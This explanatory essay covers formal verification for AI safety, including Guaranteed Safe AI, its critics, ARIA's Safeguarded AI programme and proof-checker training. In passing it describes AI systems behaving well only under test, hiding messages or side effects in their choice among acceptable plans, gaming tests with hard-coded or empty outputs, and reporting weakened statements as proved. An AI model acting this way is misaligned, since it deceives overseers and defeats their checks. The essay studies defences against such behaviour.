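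Counterexamples let people judge a rule without reading formal logic. A solver can compare two versions of the payment rule and look for a sequence of events that one allows and the other forbids, such as payment on Monday and approval on Friday. A manager can easily say whether that is acceptable. Fonseca and colleagues used a similar method on IronFleet, combining its specification with that of a simple counter. They proved that the combination allowed the counter to reach any value after a single operation, which is clearly wrong even to people who don't know what linearizability is.

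When a sentence is ambiguous, the user should choose between its readings. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) allows for this by scoring translations on whether they include all the admissible readings.

Once people have agreed on a rule, the model must not be able to weaken it. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) uses AI agents to translate the proofs in statistics papers into Lean, with one agent writing and another reviewing. The agents compare each statement with the paper before trying to prove it, and the software then records a fingerprint of the statement that reveals any later change. Wang tested KAPPA on early versions of three published papers that had later needed corrections, and it found the known error in each. Without KAPPA, the same language model reported some of the papers' statements as proved although its versions were narrower than the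 originals.

### Whether a translator can always be faithful

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can translate all of mathematics faithfully. Their example starts with a polynomial p that has whole-number coefficients. A textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation

p(n, x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>k</sub>) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>k</sub>. It then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

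That equation holds for every number r, but r exists only if n does. If p is x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − n, then p = 0 always has the solution x<sub>1</sub> = n, x<sub>2</sub> = 0, so neither n nor r exists. A natural translation uses Lean's function for the smallest member of a set, which returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean therefore sets n to 0 and r to 1, confirms that 4 = 1 + 2 + 1, and accepts the theorem.

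A faithful translator would have to refuse in such cases, so it would need to work out whether n exists. This is difficult because of the halting problem, the question of whether a given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer that question in every case. For any program, mathematicians can construct a polynomial whose equation has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. The equation therefore has no solution for some n exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, with nine or more unknowns, no program could determine whether such an n exists for every polynomial, even with a hypothetical device that solved the halting problem.

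More elaborate definitions lead to harder questions, without limit. Bastounis and colleagues therefore describe faithful translation as "harder than any computational problem". In their appendix, this means harder than any problem at a finite level of a standard ranking of unsolvable problems. The claim applies only to a translator that must always give either a faithful translation or a correct refusal.

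A translator that may answer "unknown" avoids this obstacle, because it could require a proof that n exists before using n and give up if it finds none. In the terms used for checkers, it would be sound but incomplete on this point. The theorem also doesn't predict how often translators make mistakes in practice. Evidence for that comes from cases such as Meta's textbooks and from measured error rates.

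The theorem is even less of an obstacle for narrow rules. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) defines automatic formalisation relative to a chosen part of a language and a chosen test of equal meaning. A company can restrict its rules to payments, amounts, dates and approvals, all of which a program can look up. The rule "no payment over 10,000 euros before a manager's approval" does not depend on whether an equation has a solution. Someone still has to choose the amount and anticipate payments split to stay under it, but no theorem makes this impossible.

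Default values can cause errors even in a narrow rule. Suppose a shop's agent may offer a discount only if the customer's last complaint was more than a year ago. For customers who have never complained, some databases would fill in 1 January 1970 as the date, and the monitor would approve the discount, which the shop may or may not want. The engineer can make the monitor stop when a date is missing, but then has to ask the shop how the rule should apply to those customers.

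## The proposal to guarantee the safety of a whole AI system

Guaranteed Safe AI is a proposal to put a mathematical limit on the harm that a powerful AI system could cause by anything it does, whereas a rule about payments covers only a few of its possible actions. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* for a family of approaches that several of them had already been working on. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers.

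Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave well only then. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

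### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts: a world model, a safety specification that includes how much risk people will tolerate, and a verifier that tries to prove that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model. As in the exam timetable example, the output itself is checked, so people don't have to trust the system that produced it.

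"Guaranteed" covers results of very different strength. The verifier might prove that harm never occurs in the model, or that the probability of harm is at most some number. Dalrymple and colleagues also count estimates that would approach the right answer with unlimited computing time. These are much weaker because nobody knows how far off they are today. On their 0-to-10 scale for verifiers, only levels 8 and above give strong guarantees.

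World models vary just as widely. A learned simulator that nobody can read is at one end, and a model derived from the laws of physics is near the other. Engineers can mix these in one system, for example by using a strict model of the sensors and a looser one of the people.

### One hour on a power grid

Suppose an AI plans the next hour for a small island's power grid, where supply has to match demand at every moment. The world model makes these claims about the hour:

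| Part of the grid | Claim |
|---|---|
| Demand | Always between 90 and 110 megawatts (MW) |
| Wind turbines | Always supply between 20 and 40 MW |
| Battery | Can supply or absorb up to 25 MW throughout |
| Each gas unit | Fails with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 |

The specification allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that supply and demand fail to match.

To save fuel, the AI proposes running two gas units at 30 MW each. If demand is 110 MW and wind supplies only 20 MW, the gap is 110 − 20 − 60 = 30 MW, which is more than the battery can cover. The model gives no probability for such an hour, so the verifier has to assume it will happen and rejects the plan.

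The AI then proposes 35 MW from each unit. The largest shortfall and the largest surplus are now both 20 MW, which the battery can handle. Only the failure of a gas unit could cause a mismatch. With two units, the chance of that is at most 2 in 10,000, so the plan passes.

The model never predicts the actual demand. Nora Ammann, who later directed a British programme to develop the idea, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that such a model can be vague as long as everything in it is true. However, the vagueness causes the verifier to reject some plans that would have worked.

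In *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis from May 2026, Ammann accepts that there may be no practical way to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She proposes having an AI search for a certificate of stability instead, such as a quantity that keeps falling after any disturbance until the grid is back to normal. Checking such a quantity takes much less computation than finding one.

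While the plan runs, a monitor compares the grid with the model. If demand reaches 112 MW, the model is wrong and the proof no longer applies. A simple backup controller then takes over, as in the Simplex design, and might start a reserve generator and disconnect a few factories. The backup also takes over if the AI does not have a new plan approved by the end of the hour.

The guarantee depends on the model and the specification. If wind power can drop to 10 MW, the gap can reach 30 MW and the figure of 2 in 10,000 is no longer valid. If the specification covers only supply and demand, the verifier will pass a plan even if it overloads a power line.

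Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple allowance for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification for n steps will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

With ε at 1 in 10,000 per hour, this is 99.8 per cent for a day but only 42 per cent for a year. Over long periods, ε may matter more than anything the verifier proves, but the proof can't supply it. It has to come from grid records and engineers' judgement.

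A very capable AI could also hide a message or a harmful side effect in its choice among acceptable plans. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the plan is the only correct answer, for instance because it is the cheapest. The AI could then only give that answer or decline. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work has answers that can be proved unique. The fraction is probably small.

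### The objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson wrote one of the two main critiques that Ammann answers. He points to the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its developers verified that the onboard programs would run correctly, but nobody had proved that the rover would land. The other critic is Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification but that many papers overstate what it can do.

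| Critic | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dickson | Proofs apply to symbols, and science has no complete rules for the physical world | Ammann: the model's claims have to be true, but they don't have to be exact or complete |
| Dickson | Nobody can collect good enough data on the starting conditions | Ammann: a range is often enough |
| Dickson | Guarantees will cover short periods at best | Ammann: that is enough if a backup can always take over |
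| Dickson | AI will help with proofs, but not with models and specifications until it is too late | Ammann: AI can soon help experts write and criticise models |
| Dickson | Nobody can tell whether the machine in front of them is the one in the proof | Ammann: cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware can link the two |
| Hatfield-Dodds | The weights of a large model are intractable | Ammann: the proof is not about the weights |
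| Hatfield-Dodds | A world model only moves the problem, because someone must show that it matches reality | Dalrymple and colleagues: every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a model makes them explicit |
| Hatfield-Dodds | Verified tools can't replace general AI | Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal: a powerful AI can solve formal problems and prove its solutions without having goals of its own |

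The verifier that Ammann and Omohundro propose checks the plan for the grid, not the network that wrote it, so the objection that the network has too many weights to verify doesn't apply. Hatfield-Dodds is right that even a few billion parameters are far too many for verification tools to handle usefully. Ammann largely agrees, and Omohundro concedes the point for transformers.

Dickson's first two objections are weak on the island. Engineers understand generators and batteries well, and years of meter readings show how often demand leaves a given range. Total demand is fairly steady, even though nobody can predict when one household will boil a kettle. Engineers still need evidence for the numbers, since a storm could make every gas unit more likely to fail.

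For a general assistant, the same objections seem to me decisive in practice.

To guarantee that a chatbot is safe, the world model would have to predict what people do after reading the chatbot's answers. Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, that would show accurate world models are possible. But it wouldn't show that the kind of model they need is possible. The AI's own model might be unreadable, and a safety model has to cover every route to harm, while an attacker needs only one plan that works.

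The complaint that a world model only replaces one question with another applies to every system, but the new question can be easier to answer. A grid engineer can investigate whether demand stays between 90 and 110 MW, but not whether a neural network is safe. For a general assistant, the new question is about as hard as the original.

Hatfield-Dodds's last objection is a serious challenge to the larger hope that verified tools will make general AI unnecessary, though it doesn't apply to the grid, whose operator doesn't need a general-purpose controller. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming hand-built software at many tasks. He also points out that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying that out. Omohundro would put a "gatekeeper", a program that requires a proof, in front of anything dangerous. This works only if the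 owners of dangerous equipment install one.

A commenter under Ammann's essay, evidently Hatfield-Dodds, calls the whole agenda "vaporware" and objects that its advocates talk about well-understood, closed systems when they discuss feasibility, but about the need for guarantees on all powerful AI when they discuss importance. Ammann's best answer is that many narrow uses could add up, and that secure power grids and water supplies would limit the damage from any hostile AI. That would be valuable, but it promises less than a guarantee on the AI itself.

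The same reply argues that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This is wrong for a guarantee that depends on a model, because the monitor checks whether the model still holds.

### The dispute over DNA synthesis

Max Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023 that machines for making DNA should come with safety proofs. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean that a machine must prove each sequence safe for humans. He said this would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Dickson objected that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating an entire body.

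Omohundro replied in a comment on Ammann's essay that they had never proposed this. He assumes that a biosafety board draws up a list of approved sequences and that the machine only has to refuse everything else. But the critics had some basis for their reading, because the 2024 paper he co-wrote also contains a much broader version of the proposal, one of four in circulation.

| Version | What someone must establish | Main weakness |
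|---|---|---|
| Approved list (Omohundro) | The order is on the list | Blocks every new sequence until the board approves it |
| Banned pathogens (Dalrymple and colleagues) | The order won't produce certain pathogens | Misses pathogens that nobody has listed |
| No entry into cells (Ammann) | No protein from the virus can help it enter a human cell | Blocks some gene therapies and misses toxins |
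| Low risk of any harmful use (Dalrymple and colleagues) | How molecular structure relates to disease | Needs biology that nobody has |

Hatfield-Dodds's objection defeats the last version. It also weakens Ammann's version, which doesn't require simulating a body but still requires reliable predictions about every pair of viral and human surface proteins. Ammann acknowledges that this is currently too hard.

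The approved list is still workable because its proof concerns a machine and requires no biology. The proof has to show that the machine starts synthesis only if the sequence is on the list, which is an ordinary software verification task. Protecting the machine from physical tampering is harder. The board also has to consider whether someone could order several approved fragments and join them into something dangerous. According to Omohundro, today's machines will make anything for anybody, so the list offers no protection until new machines replace them.

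### Do impossibility theorems rule it out?

Two recent papers use results related to the halting problem to argue that safety guarantees and general intelligence conflict. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once, as they define those terms.

| Property | Definition |
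|---|---|
| Safe | The system answers every question correctly or abstains |
| Trusted | People assume that the system is safe |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | The system has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution |

Their proof resembles Turing's. Let A be a safe system that judges whether programs always stop, and suppose for simplicity that A itself always finishes. Now consider this program:

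```
program G:
    if A answers "G always stops":
        run forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

If A answered that G always stops, G would run forever and A would be wrong. A is safe, so it never gives that answer, and G therefore stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this proof, but A can never state its conclusion, so a person can solve a problem that A can't. This means A is not an AGI. Building the answer into a new version of A doesn't help, because the new version has its own program G.

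The theorem covers systems that may decline to answer, and it counts declining as safe. It rules out only a safe, trusted system that can solve everything a person can prove, so it is compatible with a verifier that rejects some good plans for the grid. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case and that a safe system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

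The definition of safety also rules out only false claims, not harm. A grid controller that abstains for an hour makes no false claims, but it may leave the island without power. Abstaining is safe in practice only if there is a working backup, and the theorem doesn't cover backups.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) treats an AI as a program that can compute anything a computer can, and a safety property as any condition on what programs compute that some programs meet and others don't. It concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast for all such programs. The argument relies mainly on Rice's theorem from 1953, which shows that no algorithm can decide such a property for every program.

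A verifier that may answer "unknown" gives up completeness, so this conclusion doesn't apply to it. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can settle the question for one fixed, finite system, though it may take impossibly long. He also discusses requiring the AI to attach a proof to each action. Checking each proof stays fast, but the AI can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex, a limitation that Guaranteed Safe AI accepts from the start.

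He also proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can always tell in advance whether a safe system will still be safe after it rewrites itself. The grid's verifier doesn't have to predict this because it checks each plan the AI produces, both before and after the rewrite, provided that the AI can't rewrite the verifier.

Another theorem shows that if a checker approves a system after checking only a limited number of its behaviours, the system can always behave well in those cases and badly in others. This is a fair warning about testing, but a proof can cover every case, as the Lean proof about reading from a buffer did. A proof checker also rejects anything without a proof, however well it did in tests. Gumbau Mezquita says that checkers that reject correct behaviour add no trust. However, on a grid with a good backup, a needless rejection wastes fuel but doesn't cause a blackout.

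### ARIA's £59 million programme

The British research agency ARIA set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to try the idea in practice. In the original thesis from early 2024, the technical aim was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The political aim was for this demonstration to help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. The money was for tools, machine learning and applications.

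The machine-learning strand was meant to produce specialised AI systems that could use the programme's tools. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why he had stopped selecting a team shortly before applications closed. Every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

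Ammann's thesis of May 2026 describes the new plan. ARIA moved the £18 million meant for machine learning to the tools because, she writes, AI was progressing so quickly. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

The programme now puts cybersecurity first. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send data over the internet instead of dedicated wires. He expected software to produce results faster, and DARPA's helicopter project had already shown that verified software could withstand professional attackers. Ammann still lists balancing a power grid as a possible use, with the same combination of main controller, monitor and backup. In May 2026 the tools were fully funded,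 some of the money for applications was still unallocated, and the programme was due to end in late 2027.

The cancelled strand shows that Dalrymple had underestimated general-purpose AI. It is not evidence that the original plan was unworkable, and it supports the hope that AI would make proofs easy to produce. Claude's proofs for 239 entry points, published in October 2026, support that hope much more strongly. But Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proofs. He doubted that it would help enough with models of the physical world. A verified firewall won't resolve that doubt, because engineers can describe a computer far more exactly than a physical system such as a storm.

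The political change is a more serious setback. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems that have to go through it, and the programme no longer expects governments to agree in time to require one.

The central technical claim is also untested. ARIA's published plans describe no case in which a frontier AI has run a physical system under a guarantee of this kind. Hatfield-Dodds wrote that he would love to see a demonstration and perhaps lose his bet. One defender replied that it was unfair to expect results less than a year after the 2024 paper. A reasonable first test would be to run the AI, the verifier and the monitor for a year alongside a real grid's existing controller, without giving them control. The operators could count how often the grid left the ranges in the model and how many good plans the verifier rejected.

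## Whether these tools also make AI more capable

Some symbolic methods are more likely than others to make AI safer without making it more capable, which would be valuable to anyone who fears that more capable AI will also be more dangerous. A symbolic learner that replaces the neural network altogether is the most likely to do this, because symbolic methods lost to neural networks at most tasks. Proof checkers are the least likely, because researchers now use them to train AI models.

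### A learner that produces rules

Inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning that produces logical rules instead of weights. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) introduces it with a survey of four people.

| Person | Happy? | Works as a Lego builder? | Enjoys Lego? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bob | No | Yes | No |
| Claire | No | No | Yes |
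| Dave | No | No | No |

One common kind of learner starts with a rule that is too general, here "everyone is happy", and adds conditions until the rule leaves out all the unhappy people. Requiring a job as a Lego builder excludes Claire and Dave. Requiring that the person enjoys Lego also excludes Bob, which gives this rule:

```
happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).
```

Four people are poor evidence for a theory of happiness, but anyone can read the rule and object to it.

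Leech, Schoots and Skalse (2020), in *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming*, examined whether inductive logic programming is safer than deep learning and found that it has advantages. Users can write a requirement in logic and give it to the learner along with the data. They can also verify the finished rules. Suppose the only rule for happiness requires enjoying Lego. To prove that the rules never call someone happy who dislikes Lego, a prover assumes that they do and immediately finds a contradiction. If the rules turn out to be wrong, users can add or delete one without retraining the system.

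However, some learners that tolerate errors in the data may break a requirement. Human values are also especially hard to write in logic. A single changed answer can produce a different rule. For example, if Claire had said she was happy, the learner would have dropped the condition about jobs.

Inductive logic programming's bigger problem is performance. It needs data already expressed in symbols such as `enjoys_lego`, which a photograph doesn't contain. Leech and colleagues found that it lagged far behind neural networks on almost all tasks, and that deep learning dominated even in chemistry and protein structure prediction, where inductive logic programming had once succeeded. They counted about 130 researchers in the field worldwide, compared with about 420 at a single deep-learning laboratory and 13,000 people at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They say this low investment may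 have hidden some of the method's potential.

Combining the two kinds of learning tends to lose the advantages. If a rule relies on a network to judge from a photograph whether someone enjoys Lego, people can still read the rule, but nobody can verify the network's judgement. Leech and colleagues therefore propose using the method to learn specifications. For example, a company could show the learner payments that its directors would or would not allow without approval, including some that an employee had split to stay under the approval limit. The learner might then propose a rule about the total paid to one supplier in a day. People could read and correct this rule before giving it to a monitor or another learning system. The engineer would not have to anticipate split payments, but somebody would have to include them in the examples.

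Inductive logic programming can also make AI more capable. Cropper and Dumančić describe the Robot Scientist, which used it to form hypotheses about yeast, as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge independently. The method adds little to AI's capabilities now mainly because it can't compete with neural networks, which is also why few people would use it in place of one.

### How a proof checker trains a model

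Reinforcement learning needs a way to grade the system's attempts, and a proof checker can do this automatically. The best-documented example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail.

Suppose AlphaProof has to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. Lean displays the goal, and AlphaProof proposes a tactic, a command that carries out one step of a proof. The tactic might split the goal into two cases, n even and n odd. If it works, Lean displays the two new goals. If not, AlphaProof has to try something else. The attempt ends when Lean confirms a complete proof or the time runs out.

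AlphaProof loses 1 point for each tactic it uses, so shorter proofs score higher. When a goal splits into cases, only the longest case counts toward the score. Suppose one tactic splits a goal into an even case that takes three tactics and an odd case that takes five. The score is −1 − 5 = −6. If each case took four tactics, the score would be −5. This scoring encourages AlphaProof to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

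In AlphaProof, a network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics, or proof steps, and estimates how much work remains. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and mostly explores the promising branches. The network then learns from the proofs the search finds, so its next suggestions are better. By the end of training, AlphaProof needed far less searching to solve the same share of problems.

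This training takes an enormous number of exercises, and people had written relatively few in Lean. The researchers used a language model to turn about 1 million ordinary problems into about 80 million formal ones. Many translations could be wrong without doing any damage, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement just as well as a correct one. Training therefore avoids the difficulty that most weakens symbolic methods as safety tools, where a mistranslated payment rule can let bad payments through.

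AlphaProof's main training run used about as much computing as 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. It spent two to three days on each, training on variations of that problem. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

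### Lean-checked mathematics in autumn 2026

AI systems can now produce Lean proofs of research mathematics within hours or days. OpenAI's agents found their Navier-Stokes proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) compares this with a 2005 estimate that formalising one textbook page took 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, the 166-page paper would have required 132,800 hours of human work. The comparison is loose, since many copies of a model can work at once, but formalising a proof clearly takes far less time than it used to.

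Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in September and could do it in 30 hours by November. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

In these examples, Lean checked proofs that people or AI had already found. Many of OpenAI's October results had no Lean proof. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent of the 372 problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Its model could evidently do research mathematics without Lean checking every result.

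Smaller models may gain more from using Lean. In *Magenta*, Leang, Li and colleagues (2026) had an open model with 7 billion parameters solve problems in ordinary language, then used Lean to check the answers. When a check failed, a judge decided whether to redo the mathematics or repair only the Lean code. The combination solved all six problems from the 2026 IMO without extra training.

### Whether the skill carries over

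*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that training with Lean makes models better at more than Lean. Without that wider benefit, its effect on general capability would be small. The researchers had Claude models write proofs that paired each sentence of ordinary mathematics with a matching Lean step. Lean found the first step that failed, and another model call filtered out failures caused only by the Lean code. This produced 152,000 labelled steps without human marking.

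The researchers then trained a small model to find errors in the ordinary sentences alone. On their own test, the share of proofs in which it labelled every step correctly rose from 48.2 to 74.7 per cent. The same model reached 60.3 per cent when trained on a well-known set of human labels instead. The version trained on the researchers' labels did better than the human-trained version on three of four outside tests and worse on the fourth. The researchers' own labels were far from perfect. In the two largest classes of mathematical error, a stronger model judged 13 of every 30 steps labelled as wrong to be correct.

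An SMT solver can also supply the reward. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses one to score each step of an argument. For example, a model might be told that all managers have access to a building and that Alex is not a manager, and conclude that Alex has no access. The solver searches for a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and finds one because Alex might have access for some other reason. A step like this gets 0.1 points for correct form, while a valid and useful step gets 1. The training improved the accuracy of final answers for four models on three tests of logical reasoning. *SAT-RL* (2026) instead rewards models for learning to plan and refine their own calls to a solver.

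Results in planning are more discouraging. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a very small model on 40,000 examples from ten planning domains. It produced valid plans for 82.9 per cent of new problems from those domains but for none from two unfamiliar domains. Using the validator VAL as a source of rewards made training faster but left the score on unfamiliar domains at zero. Larger models may do better. Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2025), in *Reasoning Core*, combine planning with logic, equations and other subjects in the hope of improving reasoning more broadly.

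The reuses differ greatly in how much they are likely to add to AI's capabilities.

| Reuse | Effect on capability | Likely feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying neural networks | Training a network to be verifiable can reduce its accuracy | Very low |
| Explaining models with rules | Mostly describes what a model can already do | Very low |
| Shields | Some agents learn faster, but only at one task | Low |
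| Rule bases for answers | A chatbot can correct answers about one policy | Low |
| Tool-call monitors | Some agents complete more tasks | Moderate, mainly through deployment |
| Plan validators | Models find more valid plans, with little sign of wider skill | Moderate |
| Proof assistants | Endless exercises, with some benefit outside formal proof | High |

The difference comes mainly from the range of problems each checker covers. Lean can check solutions to problems from almost any part of mathematics, from easy to unsolved, while an airline's rules can only check actions on bookings.

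### Whether the gains are acceptable

Dalrymple called this feedback "a win-win" in ARIA's 2025 interview, when he explained why the Safeguarded AI programme had changed course. He said the programme would release its tools openly so that frontier laboratories could use them to advance formal reasoning. The laboratories want hard new tasks to train models on, and verifying a firewall could be one. Models that are better at proofs would then make the tools more useful.

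Dalrymple also argued, correctly, that proofs are harder to game than tests, though models can still game them. If a model is rewarded for writing a sorting program that passes a test on ten lists, it can store the ten correct answers in the program, but it can't prove that such a program sorts every list. If the specification only requires the output to be in order, however, the model can cheat with a program that always returns an empty list. The false proofs in Lean show that a checker can also have bugs that a model could find.

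The argument for accepting these gains in capability is that they favour work other people can check. Laboratories will train models to reason anyway, and a model that has learned to prove things can give evidence that the code it writes is safe. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries would have been far too expensive without this ability.

However, an attacker could use a similar model to find and exploit bugs like the hundreds that Claude patched in those libraries. The results with ordinary-language proofs also suggest that improvements in reasoning carry over to tasks without a proof checker.

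Safety checks can increase the use of AI even if the model itself doesn't improve. For example, a company might deploy an agent because the airline gates block the agent's forbidden cancellations, even though it still fails more than half the time. The company's customers would then be exposed to the mistakes the gates don't cover.

Few people have argued publicly that this research is harmful. In the forum discussion *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?*, one commenter knows of no design combining networks and symbols that is meaningfully safer than deep learning. The commenter says that start-ups working on such designs only add to the risk, but also thinks it is a big mistake that so little safety research goes into these designs. Another commenter would be surprised if the research did harm. Neither offers evidence about how much the research speeds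 up AI.

Whether these tools make AI more capable depends largely on what the laboratories would do without outside help. Dalrymple stopped funding specialised AI because he expected many of the abilities to arrive anyway, yet he also thought ARIA's tools could be invaluable to the laboratories. These views are compatible if the tools mainly steer training towards verification instead of speeding it up. Google DeepMind had already built its own 80 million exercises, so one more open toolkit probably adds little to general reasoning. Wider deployment is the more serious concern, because a small company can quickly install a monitor and trust it too much.

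### Funding, competition and reputation

Researchers can present much the same technique as a safety measure or as a route to more powerful AI. Google DeepMind (2024) opened its announcement of AlphaProof with the promise of artificial general intelligence that can do advanced mathematics, whereas Dalrymple recommended training on machine-checked proofs as part of a safety programme. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a planner's feedback to train models to write better planning files, and says this supports deployment where safety matters. A planner can confirm that such a file produces a plan, but not that the plan is safe.

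People who want to revive a field also choose which comparisons to make. Cropper and Dumančić include a table that compares inductive logic programming with statistical learning on the number of examples needed, the forms of data and rules, explainability and the reuse of knowledge. The table favours their field throughout and has no row for accuracy or for work with images, although they discuss the field's limitations elsewhere. The safety audit's formal abstract likewise reports that the method could satisfy many safety properties "in its home domains" but omits the method's weak performance, which is covered in the discussion.

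Dalrymple cited DARPA's work on verified software to support his plan for a verified firewall. According to the ARIA interview, Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's incoming chief executive, had led that DARPA programme. This connection gives ARIA a reason to stress the programme's success, but it doesn't change what happened when professional attackers tried to break into the helicopter.

Funding for formal proof also comes from donors whose stated aim is to improve mathematics. The AI for Math Fund, whose founding donor is the trading firm XTX Markets, supported *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), an AI system that writes Lean proofs. Whatever the donors intended, such a system can be used by safety researchers and by anyone who wants AI to reason better.

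When AI companies compete for credit, a machine-checked proof in Lean also lets a company show that its result is correct without waiting for its competitors to agree. When OpenAI and a rival group disputed credit for work on the Navier-Stokes equations, Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, contrasted the rivals' published Lean proofs with OpenAI's announcement on a call with reporters. OpenAI released its own Lean proof the same day. The rival group included a mathematician employed by Anthropic, and Willison reports that OpenAI would not invite him to be a co-author because the two companies compete.
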